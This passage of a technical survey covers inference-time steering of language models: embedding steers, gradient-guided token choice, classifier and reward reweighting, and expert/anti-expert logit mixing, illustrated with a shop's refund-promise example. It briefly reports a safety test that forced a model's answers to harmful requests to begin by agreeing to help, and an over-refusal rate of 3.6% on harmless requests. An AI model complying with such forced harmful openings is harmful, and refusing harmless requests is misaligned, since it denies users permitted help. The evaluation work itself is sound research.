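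Both methods also need the passage length in advance. COLD can let the base model finish an incomplete sentence, but COLD doesn't steer that continuation. At 50 tokens, many of MuCoLa's texts ended in repetition, because language models often give repeated phrases high probability and MuCoLa searches for high-probability text.

These limits help explain why methods that adjust logits became more common. Those methods generate each token once, stop when the reply is finished, and can show the customer each word as it is generated. They also don't need gradients through the base model. Kumar and colleagues estimate that MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding. With MuCoLa, the customer also sees nothing until the last update.

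### LM-Steer: a linear change to the output embeddings

Embeddings can also steer a model without any search. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replace each output embedding $e_v$ with

$$e_v' = (I + \varepsilon W)\,e_v$$

The matrix $W$ is learned once, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength and direction of steering. Training adjusts $W$ to make texts with the attribute more likely at $+\varepsilon$. If examples of texts without the attribute are available, training also makes those more likely at $-\varepsilon$. For GPT-2 Large, $W$ has 1.6 million entries, or 0.2% of the model's size.

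If $c$ is the last hidden state, the logit of token $v$ changes by $\varepsilon\,c^\top W e_v$. This change depends on the context, unlike the change from adding a fixed steering vector to $c$. Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with other methods on prompts that can lead GPT-2 to write toxic text, generating 25 continuations for each prompt.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
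|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 1 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 270 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 1.98 |
| MuCoLa | 8.8% | 29.9 | 24.0 |
| LM-Steer | 8.9% | 28.3 | 1.24 |

The models differ in size, so small differences in their results mean little, but LM-Steer matched MuCoLa in about a twentieth of the time. A deployer who keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed can also avoid the extra 24% in generation time by computing the changed embedding table once.

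A matrix $W$ trained on one model can also steer another. If a linear map $H$ converts the second model's embeddings into the first's, the second model's steering matrix is $H^\top W H$. Han and colleagues transferred a matrix from GPT-2 Large to smaller and larger models this way, and it kept part of its effect.

The method is less useful for attributes that don't depend on wording. Han and colleagues say it is unsuited to syntax or to persuasion that depends on reasoning. Fluency can also suffer. In Pynadath and Zhang's sentiment test, a classifier gave LM-Steer's text the lowest grammaticality score of five methods, 0.56 compared with 0.86 for Pynadath and Zhang's own method. The shop could probably use LM-Steer to make replies sound less definite, but it would need to check whether the replies actually promised less.

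### Using gradients to choose real tokens

Pynadath and Zhang's method, DAB, keeps the gradient but drops the soft tokens. The base model first writes an ordinary draft. The program represents each token as a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other vocabulary entry, then computes the gradient of the guide's score. This estimates how much each possible replacement would help at each position. The program samples one *bias token* $b_i$ per position from these estimates, and the base model rewrites the draft from left to right with adjusted logits:

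$$u_{i,v} - w_i r_i\,\lVert e_{b_i} - e_v \rVert^2$$

The weight $w_i$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $r_i$ scales it to the size of the logits. The adjustment lowers the logits least for tokens whose embeddings are close to the bias token's, so the base model can choose a similar word that fits the sentence. The gradient passes only through the guide. DAB produced 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, an earlier method that optimises continuous biases.

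Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, extend this idea to large reward models and intervene at only a few positions. Their method, GGRO, works as follows:

1. The base model writes greedily until the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
2. The text up to that point forms a segment. The reward model scores it, and the gradient indicates which replacement for its first token would raise the score most.
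3. The program inserts that *nudging token*, and the base model rewrites the rest of the segment.
4. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

At an entropy threshold of 1.5, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text. The base model writes everything else, which avoids the incoherence of earlier methods that change every position. But entropy can be low even when the most likely token is a mistake. After "The refund is", the shop's four probabilities have an entropy of 1.14 with natural logarithms, so GGRO wouldn't intervene, even though "guaranteed" has a probability of 0.50.

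Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In their safety test, they forced each answer to a harmful request to begin with an agreement to help. SEA, the method from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applies Langevin dynamics to logits using a reward model.

| Method | Harmful answers | Helpfulness, out of 10 | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
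| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO's clearest gain is in safety. When the segments were sampled without the gradient, the rate of harmful answers rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, or about two of the 210 questions. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, the judge preferred GGRO on 45.3% of prompts and best-of-64 on 44.7%. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

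Lin and Zhang describe the overhead as minimal, but they give no timing for ordinary sampling. On the helpfulness test, GGRO took about 2.5 minutes to write one reply of at most 150 tokens, while best-of-64 took 2.0 minutes for all 64 replies. If best-of-64 ran in batches of eight, as it did in their memory test, each batch took about 15 seconds. One ordinary reply should take no longer than that, so GGRO was probably at least ten times slower than ordinary sampling. On longer reasoning answers, GGRO was about four times faster than best-of-64.

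Other work from 2026 keeps the relaxation but revises it. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) still runs gradient descent on token logits, combining a reward model's gradients with a term that keeps the answer close to what the language model would generate. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies models that fill in all positions in parallel. Its method uses averaged embeddings where the model is confident and real tokens where it is uncertain, because a reward model gives unreliable gradients when the surrounding text mixes many possible tokens. This raised reward-model scores by about 33% over an earlier gradient method, but a separate quality score rose only from 4.19 to 4.22 on one benchmark. Most of the gain may therefore come from fitting the reward model more than from improving the text.

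### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the base model | Where gradients pass | What the guide must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Submit averaged embeddings, read all logits | Base model and guide | Vocabulary |
| MuCoLa | Read the embedding table, submit its vectors, read all logits | Base model and guide | Embedding table |
| LM-Steer | Change the output embeddings | Output layer, during training only | No separate guide |
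| DAB | Read the embedding table, change all logits | Guide only | Vocabulary |
| GGRO | Read all logits, insert tokens | Guide only | Vocabulary, unless the program converts the nudging token |

Lin and Zhang always paired a base model with a reward model from the same family, so they didn't test that conversion. They tested a version of GGRO that replaces entropy with the probability of the top token. This version let through 32% of harmful requests, compared with 26% for the entropy version, but it could run on an interface that returns one logprob per token and accepts prefill.

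*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a method that needs no gradients. The method changes the prompt's input embeddings slightly, generates completions, and uses the differences in their toxicity scores to estimate which direction to move the embeddings. The base model still writes ordinary tokens, so nothing has to be converted back. The paper calls this black-box control, but the program must submit vectors that don't match any token. The shop could use the method on a server it runs itself, but not through Gemini's or Claude's API or a commercial embedding endpoint.

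## Reweighting full logits with a classifier or reward model

With full-logit access, the base model runs once per token, as it would anyway, and a guide adjusts the logits before the program samples.

### The common loop

At each step, the program does the following:

1. It reads the base model's logits for the next token.
2. It keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest logits and rules out the rest.
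3. It attaches each of those tokens to the prefix, and the guide scores the $k$ extended prefixes.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight $w$ and adds the result to the token's logit.
5. It applies the softmax to the $k$ adjusted logits, samples a token and appends it.

If $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $s_v$ is the guide's score for the prefix with $v$ attached, the adjusted logit is

$$u_v' = u_v + w\,s_v$$

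When the score is the logarithm of a classifier's probability and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, which gave "guaranteed" a probability of 0.11 in the refund example. Raising $w$ to 2 lowers "guaranteed" to 0.02 and raises "possible" from 0.55 to 0.62.

Some methods add the score itself instead of its logarithm. This changes how much each difference between scores matters, so a weight chosen for one kind of method can't be reused in the other. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between scores of 0.1 and 0.8 is about 18 times the gap between 0.8 and 0.9. On the plain scale, it is only 7 times as large. If the shop added its plain scores with a weight of 10, the probability of "guaranteed" would fall almost to zero, but that of "pending" would rise from 0.05 to 0.28, because its score is slightly higher than that of "possible".

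### FUDGE: forecasting the finished text

FUDGE scores the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Because its classifier scores unfinished text, it can favour a word whose only use is to set up a later one. Yang and Klein tested this by giving GPT-2 Medium the first line of a Shakespeare couplet. The model had to write a second line in iambic metre that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence after ten syllables. In one example, where the line had to rhyme with "fear", the model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

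FUDGE used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added their three log-probabilities to the logits. This multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose one classifier for promises and another for commitments to pay both give "guaranteed" a score of 0.1. If the two attributes always occur together, the correct joint score is 0.1, but adding the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.01.

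A rule-based checker judged the lines that each method wrote for 154 openings:

| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning at the same grammaticality, but its perplexity was well above the base model's. Some increase is unavoidable, because few of the lines the base model is likely to write rhyme and scan. Shakespeare's lines passed the checker only 45% of the time, partly because it rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor. They suspect that this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer, which PPLM's classifiers use, whereas FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input.

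On a topic task, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and found them slightly more fluent. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. On the same task, a simpler form of weighted decoding, which added a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list, produced texts that raters judged to be on topic 49% of the time. Raters gave these texts 2.50 out of 5 for fluency and FUDGE's 4.21 in the same comparison. FUDGE's advantage over this simpler method therefore comes from its forecast, since both methods change only logits.

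In the third task, making translations from Spanish more formal, FUDGE raised the average formality score slightly, from 0.41 to 0.48, and left BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, almost unchanged at 22.2. Passing the finished translations through a rewriting model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.6, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

### What 60,000 scores cost

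With 200 candidates at each step, a 300-token reply requires 60,000 prefix scores. If the guide rereads the reply so far with each candidate token added, it processes about 9 million reply tokens and also reads the customer's message 60,000 times.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces this computation with a *unidirectional* guide, in which each token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it. Such a guide can cache its earlier computations, as the base model does, and process only the candidate. The method, RAD, also scores fewer candidates, usually 20 or 50. FUDGE's metre classifier is unidirectional and could work the same way, but its rhyme and topic classifiers process text in both directions, so every new token changes their representation of the whole text.

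Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had already found a way to score the entire vocabulary without trying the candidates one by one. Their guide is a small language model trained on labelled texts, with the label placed in front of each text. At each step it predicts the next token twice, once under the wanted label $c$ and once under the opposite label $\bar c$. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a classification of every possible extended prefix:

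$$P(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{P(y_{\le t} \mid c)}{P(y_{\le t} \mid c) + P(y_{\le t} \mid \bar c)}$$

Suppose the words "The refund is" are equally likely under the shop's two labels, and the guide then gives "guaranteed" a probability of 0.05 under "no promise" and 0.45 under "promise". The score for "guaranteed" is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 0.1. The same two passes also score every other word. Krause and colleagues also adjusted the evidence for the length of the text, which made generation more reliable but meant the score was no longer an exact probability.

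One-pass scorers like that of Rashid and colleagues halve this computation again, but they process only the prefix and have to predict each candidate token's effect from it.

The table compares these options for a 300-token reply. The last column uses Deng and Raffel's estimates of computation per token, with GPT-2 Small as the guide and LLaMA 65B as the base model. It excludes the prompt.

| How the guide scores | Tokens it processes | Computation relative to the base model's |
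|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates, rereading the reply | 9,030,000 | 40 times |
| 200 candidates, with caching | 60,000 | 26% |
| 20 candidates, with caching | 6,000 | 2.6% |
| Whole vocabulary, two passes | 600 | 0.3% |
| Whole vocabulary, one pass | 300 | 0.1% |

The relative amount of added computation depends as much on the size of the base model as on the method. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the cached guide with 200 candidates would do 24 times the base model's computation instead of 26% of it. Caching also takes memory, because the program has to keep and copy the guide's cached values for the candidates. This memory use reduces the number of replies a server can generate at once.

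Measured times confirm that these methods look slow when the base model is small. Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) found in *LiFi* that FUDGE took 4.7 times as long as unsteered GPT-2 Medium. When Krause and colleagues steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with a 345-million-parameter guide, each token took 0.095 seconds, compared with 0.060 without steering and 3.116 with PPLM.

### Did the cheaper guides steer as well?

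Krause and colleagues trained one guide on movie reviews and used it to control the tone of continuations of book chapters. Raters scored positivity from 1 to 5, and unsteered text scored 3.18. Steering towards a positive tone raised the score to 3.65 with GeDi and 3.53 with PPLM, while steering towards a negative tone lowered it to 1.98 with GeDi and 2.62 with PPLM. GeDi therefore matched or beat PPLM in about a thirtieth of the time, although the test used only 50 prompts.

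Raters thought 61% of the positive text the guide wrote by itself resembled movie reviews, compared with 2% when it steered GPT-2 XL. Words typical of reviews are likely under both labels, so their probabilities cancel out in the ratio, leaving only the difference in tone. The same cancellation could help a shop use labelled examples from an email archive without making its chat replies sound like emails.

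In a test with 100 samples per model, the average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Krause and colleagues always chose the most likely token and found that they needed to penalize repeated words to keep the text from degenerating, so the quality scores for every model reflect that penalty.

Deng and Raffel ran a larger toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations per prompt:

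| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, weight 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, weight 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| RAD, 50 candidates, weight 300 | 0.1% | 32.8 |

RAD nearly eliminated toxic continuations with a small loss of fluency. Quark, which retrains the base model, had a toxicity rate of 3.5% and a perplexity of 12.5. The scores in this table can't be compared with Han and colleagues' figures for LM-Steer, where unsteered GPT-2 had a toxicity rate of 52.0%, because the commercial service that rates toxicity changes over time. Deng and Raffel had to rescore the outputs of most earlier methods for the same reason.

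### Reward models in place of classifiers

The guides so far each learned one attribute from labelled text. A reward model trained on human preferences covers a broader and vaguer goal, such as helpfulness, and many deployers can download one. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) used an ordinary reward model to rescore 10 candidate tokens at each step, giving the reward a weight of 1.5. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on preferred answers.

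ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided the decoding and measured the gain. In a more independent test on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding 64.3% of the time. The figures were 54.3% against top-k sampling and 55.3% against top-p. Because ties count in favour of ARGS, a method no better than sampling would score above 50%, so the last two figures are weak evidence that ARGS improves on sampling.

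A likely reason is that ARGS uses the reward model to score unfinished text. Xie and colleagues found that reward models judge short prefixes only slightly better than chance. Mudgal and colleagues avoided the problem by training a value function on prefixes, which they used to score all possible next tokens with one call per step. In their tests on a small PaLM 2 model, this token-by-token form of controlled decoding lengthened replies more at a given KL divergence than fine-tuning with DPO or IPO, two methods that train on preferences. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, it offered little improvement over the other methods.

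Helpfulness is harder to measure than length, so a noisier scorer probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the same scorers produced substantial gains when used to choose among blocks of up to 32 tokens. One token rarely changes the expected helpfulness of a reply by much, so a small scoring error can hide the change. Two blocks of text differ more, which makes the better one easier to identify.

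*GenARM* (2024) took another route and used a token-level reward model as the guide. Putting its reward, the sum of log-probabilities that *PARM* describes, into the target $p\,e^{r/\beta}$ and applying it one token at a time gives

$$p'(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})\,\pi_r(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_r(v \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the reward model gives to token $v$. In the terms of the common loop, the score is $\log \pi_r$ and the weight is $1/\beta$. A single pass scores the whole vocabulary, as in ordinary generation, and the guide no longer has to treat a fragment as if it were a finished answer.

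To balance several preferences, GenARM trains a reward model for each and adds their scores, using weights the user chooses. If the shop wanted replies that were both helpful and cautious, it would have to run two reward models at every step. According to *UniARM*, PARM avoids the second pass by combining the preferences in the parameters of one reward model.

### Choosing the number of candidates, the weight and the scorer

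Increasing $k$ gives the guide more candidates but admits words to which the base model assigns low probability. In Deng and Raffel's toxicity test, going from 20 to 50 candidates at a weight of 10 raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9. Keeping 20 candidates and raising the weight from 10 to 200 raised it only to 15.9. RAD's good fluency therefore depends partly on its short candidate list, and a deployer who tunes only the weight could overlook $k$, which had the larger effect on perplexity in this test.

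Adding candidates also brings diminishing returns. Yang and Klein counted how many topic words outside the given list appeared in each text. The average rose from 0.54 with 100 candidates to 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. Khanov and colleagues saw little difference between 10 and 40 candidates.

A weight of 1 is the natural starting point if the guide outputs well-calibrated probabilities, because it gives the Bayes target. Yang and Klein kept it at 1 for couplets. For their topic task, requiring every word on a list to appear would be too strict, so they scaled the scores as if the text had to include a given number of randomly chosen words from the list. Raising that number from 2 to 8 increased the average count of new topic words from 0.49 to 0.76, and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5. Reward models have no natural scale, so their weight has to come from a search on tuning prompts. Khanov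 and colleagues found that the reward itself began to fall once the weight was too high, possibly because the loop then selected tokens for immediate gains at the expense of the whole answer.

The scorer can be much smaller than the base model. FUDGE's classifiers were small recurrent networks, and Khanov and colleagues got similar results from OPT reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. Sharing a tokenizer seems to matter more than size. Deng and Raffel's GPT-2 Small guide, at a weight of 100 with 20 candidates, reduced the toxic rate to 0.5% on GPT-2 Large but only to 8.1% on LLaMA 65B. They suspect the tokenizers are the cause, because LLaMA can split text where GPT-2 wouldn't, which leaves the guide scoring unfamiliar fragments. They recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the guide.

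### Varying the strength within a reply

A constant weight steers every word equally strongly, including words that grammar already determines. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) varies the weight according to entropy. In the paper's measurements on a dialogue model, prepositions had an average entropy of 3.0 and nouns 4.8, so nouns can be steered more strongly without damaging the sentence.

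ECO computes the entropy $e$ of two distributions over the candidates: the base model's probabilities and the attribute classifier's scores, each normalised to sum to 1. It raises each to the power

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e}$$

and multiplies the classifier's exponent by the usual weight. The shop's four words have a base entropy of 1.14, which gives an exponent of 1.47. If the base model were nearly certain of the next word, with an entropy of 0.1, its exponent would be 1.91, and the guide would have relatively less influence. The exponents always lie between 1 and 2, so the adjustment can never more than double or halve the guide's influence relative to the base model's.

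Shin and colleagues compared methods at equal grammaticality, which makes the comparison fair, since any method can raise accuracy by sacrificing fluency. On a small dialogue model, ECO raised FUDGE's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0% for emotions and from 41.1% to 46.4% for types of utterance, such as questions.

The gains were less impressive on Llama 2 7B, where the guide was Director, which adds a second output layer to the base model to score every token in one pass. ECO raised emotion accuracy from 75.43% to 75.66%, or three more correct replies among 1,286. On a second dataset, the gain was 2.7 points for emotion alone and 5 to 6 points when emotion and utterance type were controlled together. Asking Llama 2 for the emotion in the prompt gave 76.3% accuracy on the first dataset, slightly more than either version of steering. A deployer whose model follows instructions should therefore test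 a plain prompt before building a steering system. Steering looks most useful when several attributes have to hold at once, since prompting for both attributes on the first dataset achieved only 58.7% and 29.6% accuracy.

Researchers still use token-level reward guidance as a baseline. For example, Lin and Zhang (2026) ran ARGS on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 25 candidates. They set the weight to 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety and two reasoning benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro.

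Steering a model that reasons before it answers takes more computation, and the training data is harder to collect. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply, scoring 200 candidates at every step takes over a million scores, while a one-pass guide needs 5,300 passes. The operator of an open-weight model can avoid most of this computation by starting the guide where the reply begins, but by then the reasoning may already contain a decision to grant the refund. To steer the reasoning as well, the shop would have to train its scorer on unfinished reasoning, labelled by whether the eventual reply contained a promise, because a training set of replies alone includes no such text.

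### Diagnosing a bad reply

When steering fails, a log of each step's candidates, base probabilities and guide scores usually reveals the cause.

When a reply is fluent but contains a promise, the guide's scores help identify the cause. If the guide gave all the candidates at each step nearly the same score, raising the weight will do little except amplify noise, and the guide needs better training. If the scores differed, the weight may be too low. The logits of "guaranteed" and "possible" differ by 0.51, and the logarithms of their scores differ by 2.08, so any weight below about 0.25 leaves "guaranteed" more likely than "possible". If the guide gave high scores throughout, it did not detect the promise, and stronger steering would only produce more replies of the same kind.

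The prompt can also work against the steering. In Shi and colleagues' tests, FUDGE produced positive text from 95% of neutral openings but only 43% of negative ones, and perplexity rose from 46 to 95. If an angry customer's message leads the base model to offer compensation, changing the system prompt may work better for the shop than raising the weight.

If the text has the attribute but repeats itself, usually either the weight is too high or the guide keeps rewarding something the text already contains. Perplexity is a poor way to detect this repetition. When Yang and Klein doubled the bonus in their simple word-list method from 4 to 8, the text became repetitive, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.74 to 0.09. Yet perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5, because repeated text is easy to predict. The shop should track the share of distinct word pairs alongside perplexity and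 lower the weight when that share drops. A repetition penalty such as GeDi's also helps, but it would discourage the word "refund" in a reply that needs it several times.

The remaining failure occurs when a wanted token falls outside the top $k$, where no weight can bring it back. To check for this, the shop can feed a reply that a human agent would approve through the base model and record each token's rank. If an essential word ranks 350th, a guide that scores only 200 candidates can't select it at that point. Deng and Raffel's results show the same effect on a larger scale. At a weight of 50, going from 20 to 50 candidates raised the share of positive continuations from 51% to 62% after negative openings, but only from 96.3% to 96.7% after neutral ones. Average perplexity in the positive test also worsened, from 22 to 34. Scoring the whole vocabulary removes the limit, but the wanted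 word still needs a score high enough to overcome its low base probability. Rewording the prompt so that the base model ranks the word higher avoids both problems.

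## Reweighting full logits with pairs of small language models

FUDGE, GeDi and RAD each turn the guide's output into a score for the attribute. A pair of small language models can steer without that step. At each token, the program takes the logits of an expert, which shows the wanted behaviour, and an anti-expert, which lacks it, and adds the difference to the base model's logits:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

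After the softmax, each token's probability is its base probability multiplied by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, with that ratio raised to the power $\alpha$ (the steering strength), and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the expert and anti-expert give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only the rescaling changes its base probability.

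### The refund example

Suppose the shop fine-tunes one copy of a small model, the expert, on replies without promises and another copy, the anti-expert, on replies with them. After "The refund is", the expert's logit for "guaranteed" is 2 lower than the anti-expert's. The expert's logits for "possible" and "pending" are each 1 higher than the anti-expert's, and both models give "denied" the same logit.

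| Next word | Base probability | Logit difference | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guaranteed | 0.50 | −2 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| possible | 0.30 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| denied | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| pending | 0.05 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the base probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-2}$, $e$, 1 and $e$. The products are 0.068, 0.815, 0.150 and 0.136, and dividing each by their sum, 1.169, gives the steered probabilities. "Denied" loses probability even though the guides score it equally, because "possible" gains so much. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.54 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 2$.

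As $\alpha$ increases further, the output approaches a distribution over only the tokens with the largest difference, not the expert's distribution. In the limit, "possible" would have a probability of 0.86 and "pending" 0.14, regardless of the probabilities the expert assigns them.

The boost depends on the ratio of the two guides' probabilities, so it can be large even for a word that neither guide expects. *CoGate* (2026), which describes a method for generating secure code, criticises DExperts and similar methods for ignoring how confident the expert is.

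### Why the difference acts as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, justify the formula with the reward target $p\,e^{r/\beta}$. Let $p$ be a model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the same model afterwards, and define the reward as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Then $p\,e^{r/\beta} = p \cdot \pi/p = \pi$. Any fine-tuned model is therefore the best solution for some reward, even if nobody wrote that reward down. *Emulated fine-tuning* takes this implicit reward from a small pair and applies it to a larger base model:

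$$p'(y) \propto p_{\text{large}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(y)}{p_{\text{small}}(y)}$$

Applying this one token at a time gives the logit formula with $\alpha = 1$. This token-by-token version matches the whole-answer target exactly when the small untuned model is the base model, because the ratios then average to 1 at every step. With a larger base model they generally don't, so the token-by-token version only approximates the target.

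Mitchell and colleagues used the method to study what each stage of training contributes. They combined small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Applying a small tuned pair to a large base model produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large one. Applying a large pair to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the common view that pretraining supplies knowledge and fine-tuning shapes how a model responds. However, GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of factual accuracy. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, although it was right in 77% of the disagreements that the researchers rechecked.

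Implicit rewards can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then smoothly adjusted the balance between the two by changing the weights on their rewards, without further training.

### DExperts: toxicity and sentiment

In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the expert and anti-expert formula to control attributes of generated text. To steer GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on online comments. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had. Both sets came from the same source, so their shared style largely cancels out, as it does in GeDi.

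DExperts applies a top-p cut-off of 0.9 to the base model's distribution before it adds the difference. Without this rule, a token with a base probability of one in a million and a logit difference of 10 would outweigh every sensible word at $\alpha = 2$, because the difference would multiply its weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. But the rule can remove good words. In the refund example, the three most likely words add up to 0.95, so DExperts would drop "pending" even though the expert favours it.

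The toxicity test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations each and $\alpha = 2$:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, GPT-2 Small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, GPT-2 Large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 |

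The expert was only slightly less toxic than the unsteered model, so most of the improvement comes from the contrast between the guides. Small guides removed as much toxicity as large ones but made the text somewhat less fluent. Human raters saw a smaller effect. They judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The raters compared single continuations, so their result measures something different from the table, which counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic.

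The guides need little data. Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card. The shop could therefore try the method with a few hundred labelled replies of each kind.

For sentiment, DExperts used guides trained on about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative movie reviews, with $\alpha$ set to 3.2. The share of positive continuations rose from 50.0% to 94.5% after neutral openings, and from 0% to 36.4% after openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. Used alone, the positive expert reached 43.8% on those negative openings. But its perplexity over the whole positive test was 64.3, compared with 45.8 for DExperts, because it tended to turn every text into a movie review.

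With only a negative anti-expert, the figure for negative openings was 4.4%. Steering away from one kind of text gives the base model little guidance on what to write instead. An anti-expert trained on promises might be enough to stop the shop's model from promising refunds, but the shop also needs an expert if it wants replies that explain its returns process.

### Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weak model

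*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) pairs a strong model, such as GPT-2 XL, with a weak "amateur", such as GPT-2 Small. The method assumes that the amateur has the same faults as the strong model, but worse, so subtracting its log-probabilities favours what only the strong model has learned. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes the rule in two steps. The program discards every token whose probability under the strong model is below a set fraction of the top token's. From the rest, it picks the token whose log-probability under the strong model most exceeds its log-probability under the amateur.

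*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes a version for sampling, with strength $\beta$, as

$$z = (1 + \beta)\,z_{\text{strong}} - \beta\,z_{\text{weak}}$$

This has the same form as DExperts with only an anti-expert, but the subtracted model is a generic weak model rather than one that represents the unwanted behavior. It doesn't promise refunds any more reliably than the base model does, so subtracting it may improve the shop's replies in general, but there is no particular reason to expect fewer promises.

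### Proxy-tuning: borrowing a small model's fine-tuning

Alisa Liu, first author of DExperts, later applied the same formula to fine-tuning in general. In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small tuned model and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning. Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B with the 7B chat model and the untuned 7B model, at $\alpha = 1$. The last column shows how much of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's own 70B chat model proxy-tuning closed.

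| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| Grade-school maths, accuracy | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| Hateful prompts, toxic replies | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
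| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report that the method closes an average of 88% of the gap. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the untuned 70B model is such a weak starting point that the 7B chat model alone closes about 76%. For a deployer who already has the small chat model, the more useful figure is the gain from adding the large one, which is 5.5 points on instructions, 9 on maths and 3 to 4 on misleading questions.

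#### Which skills transfer

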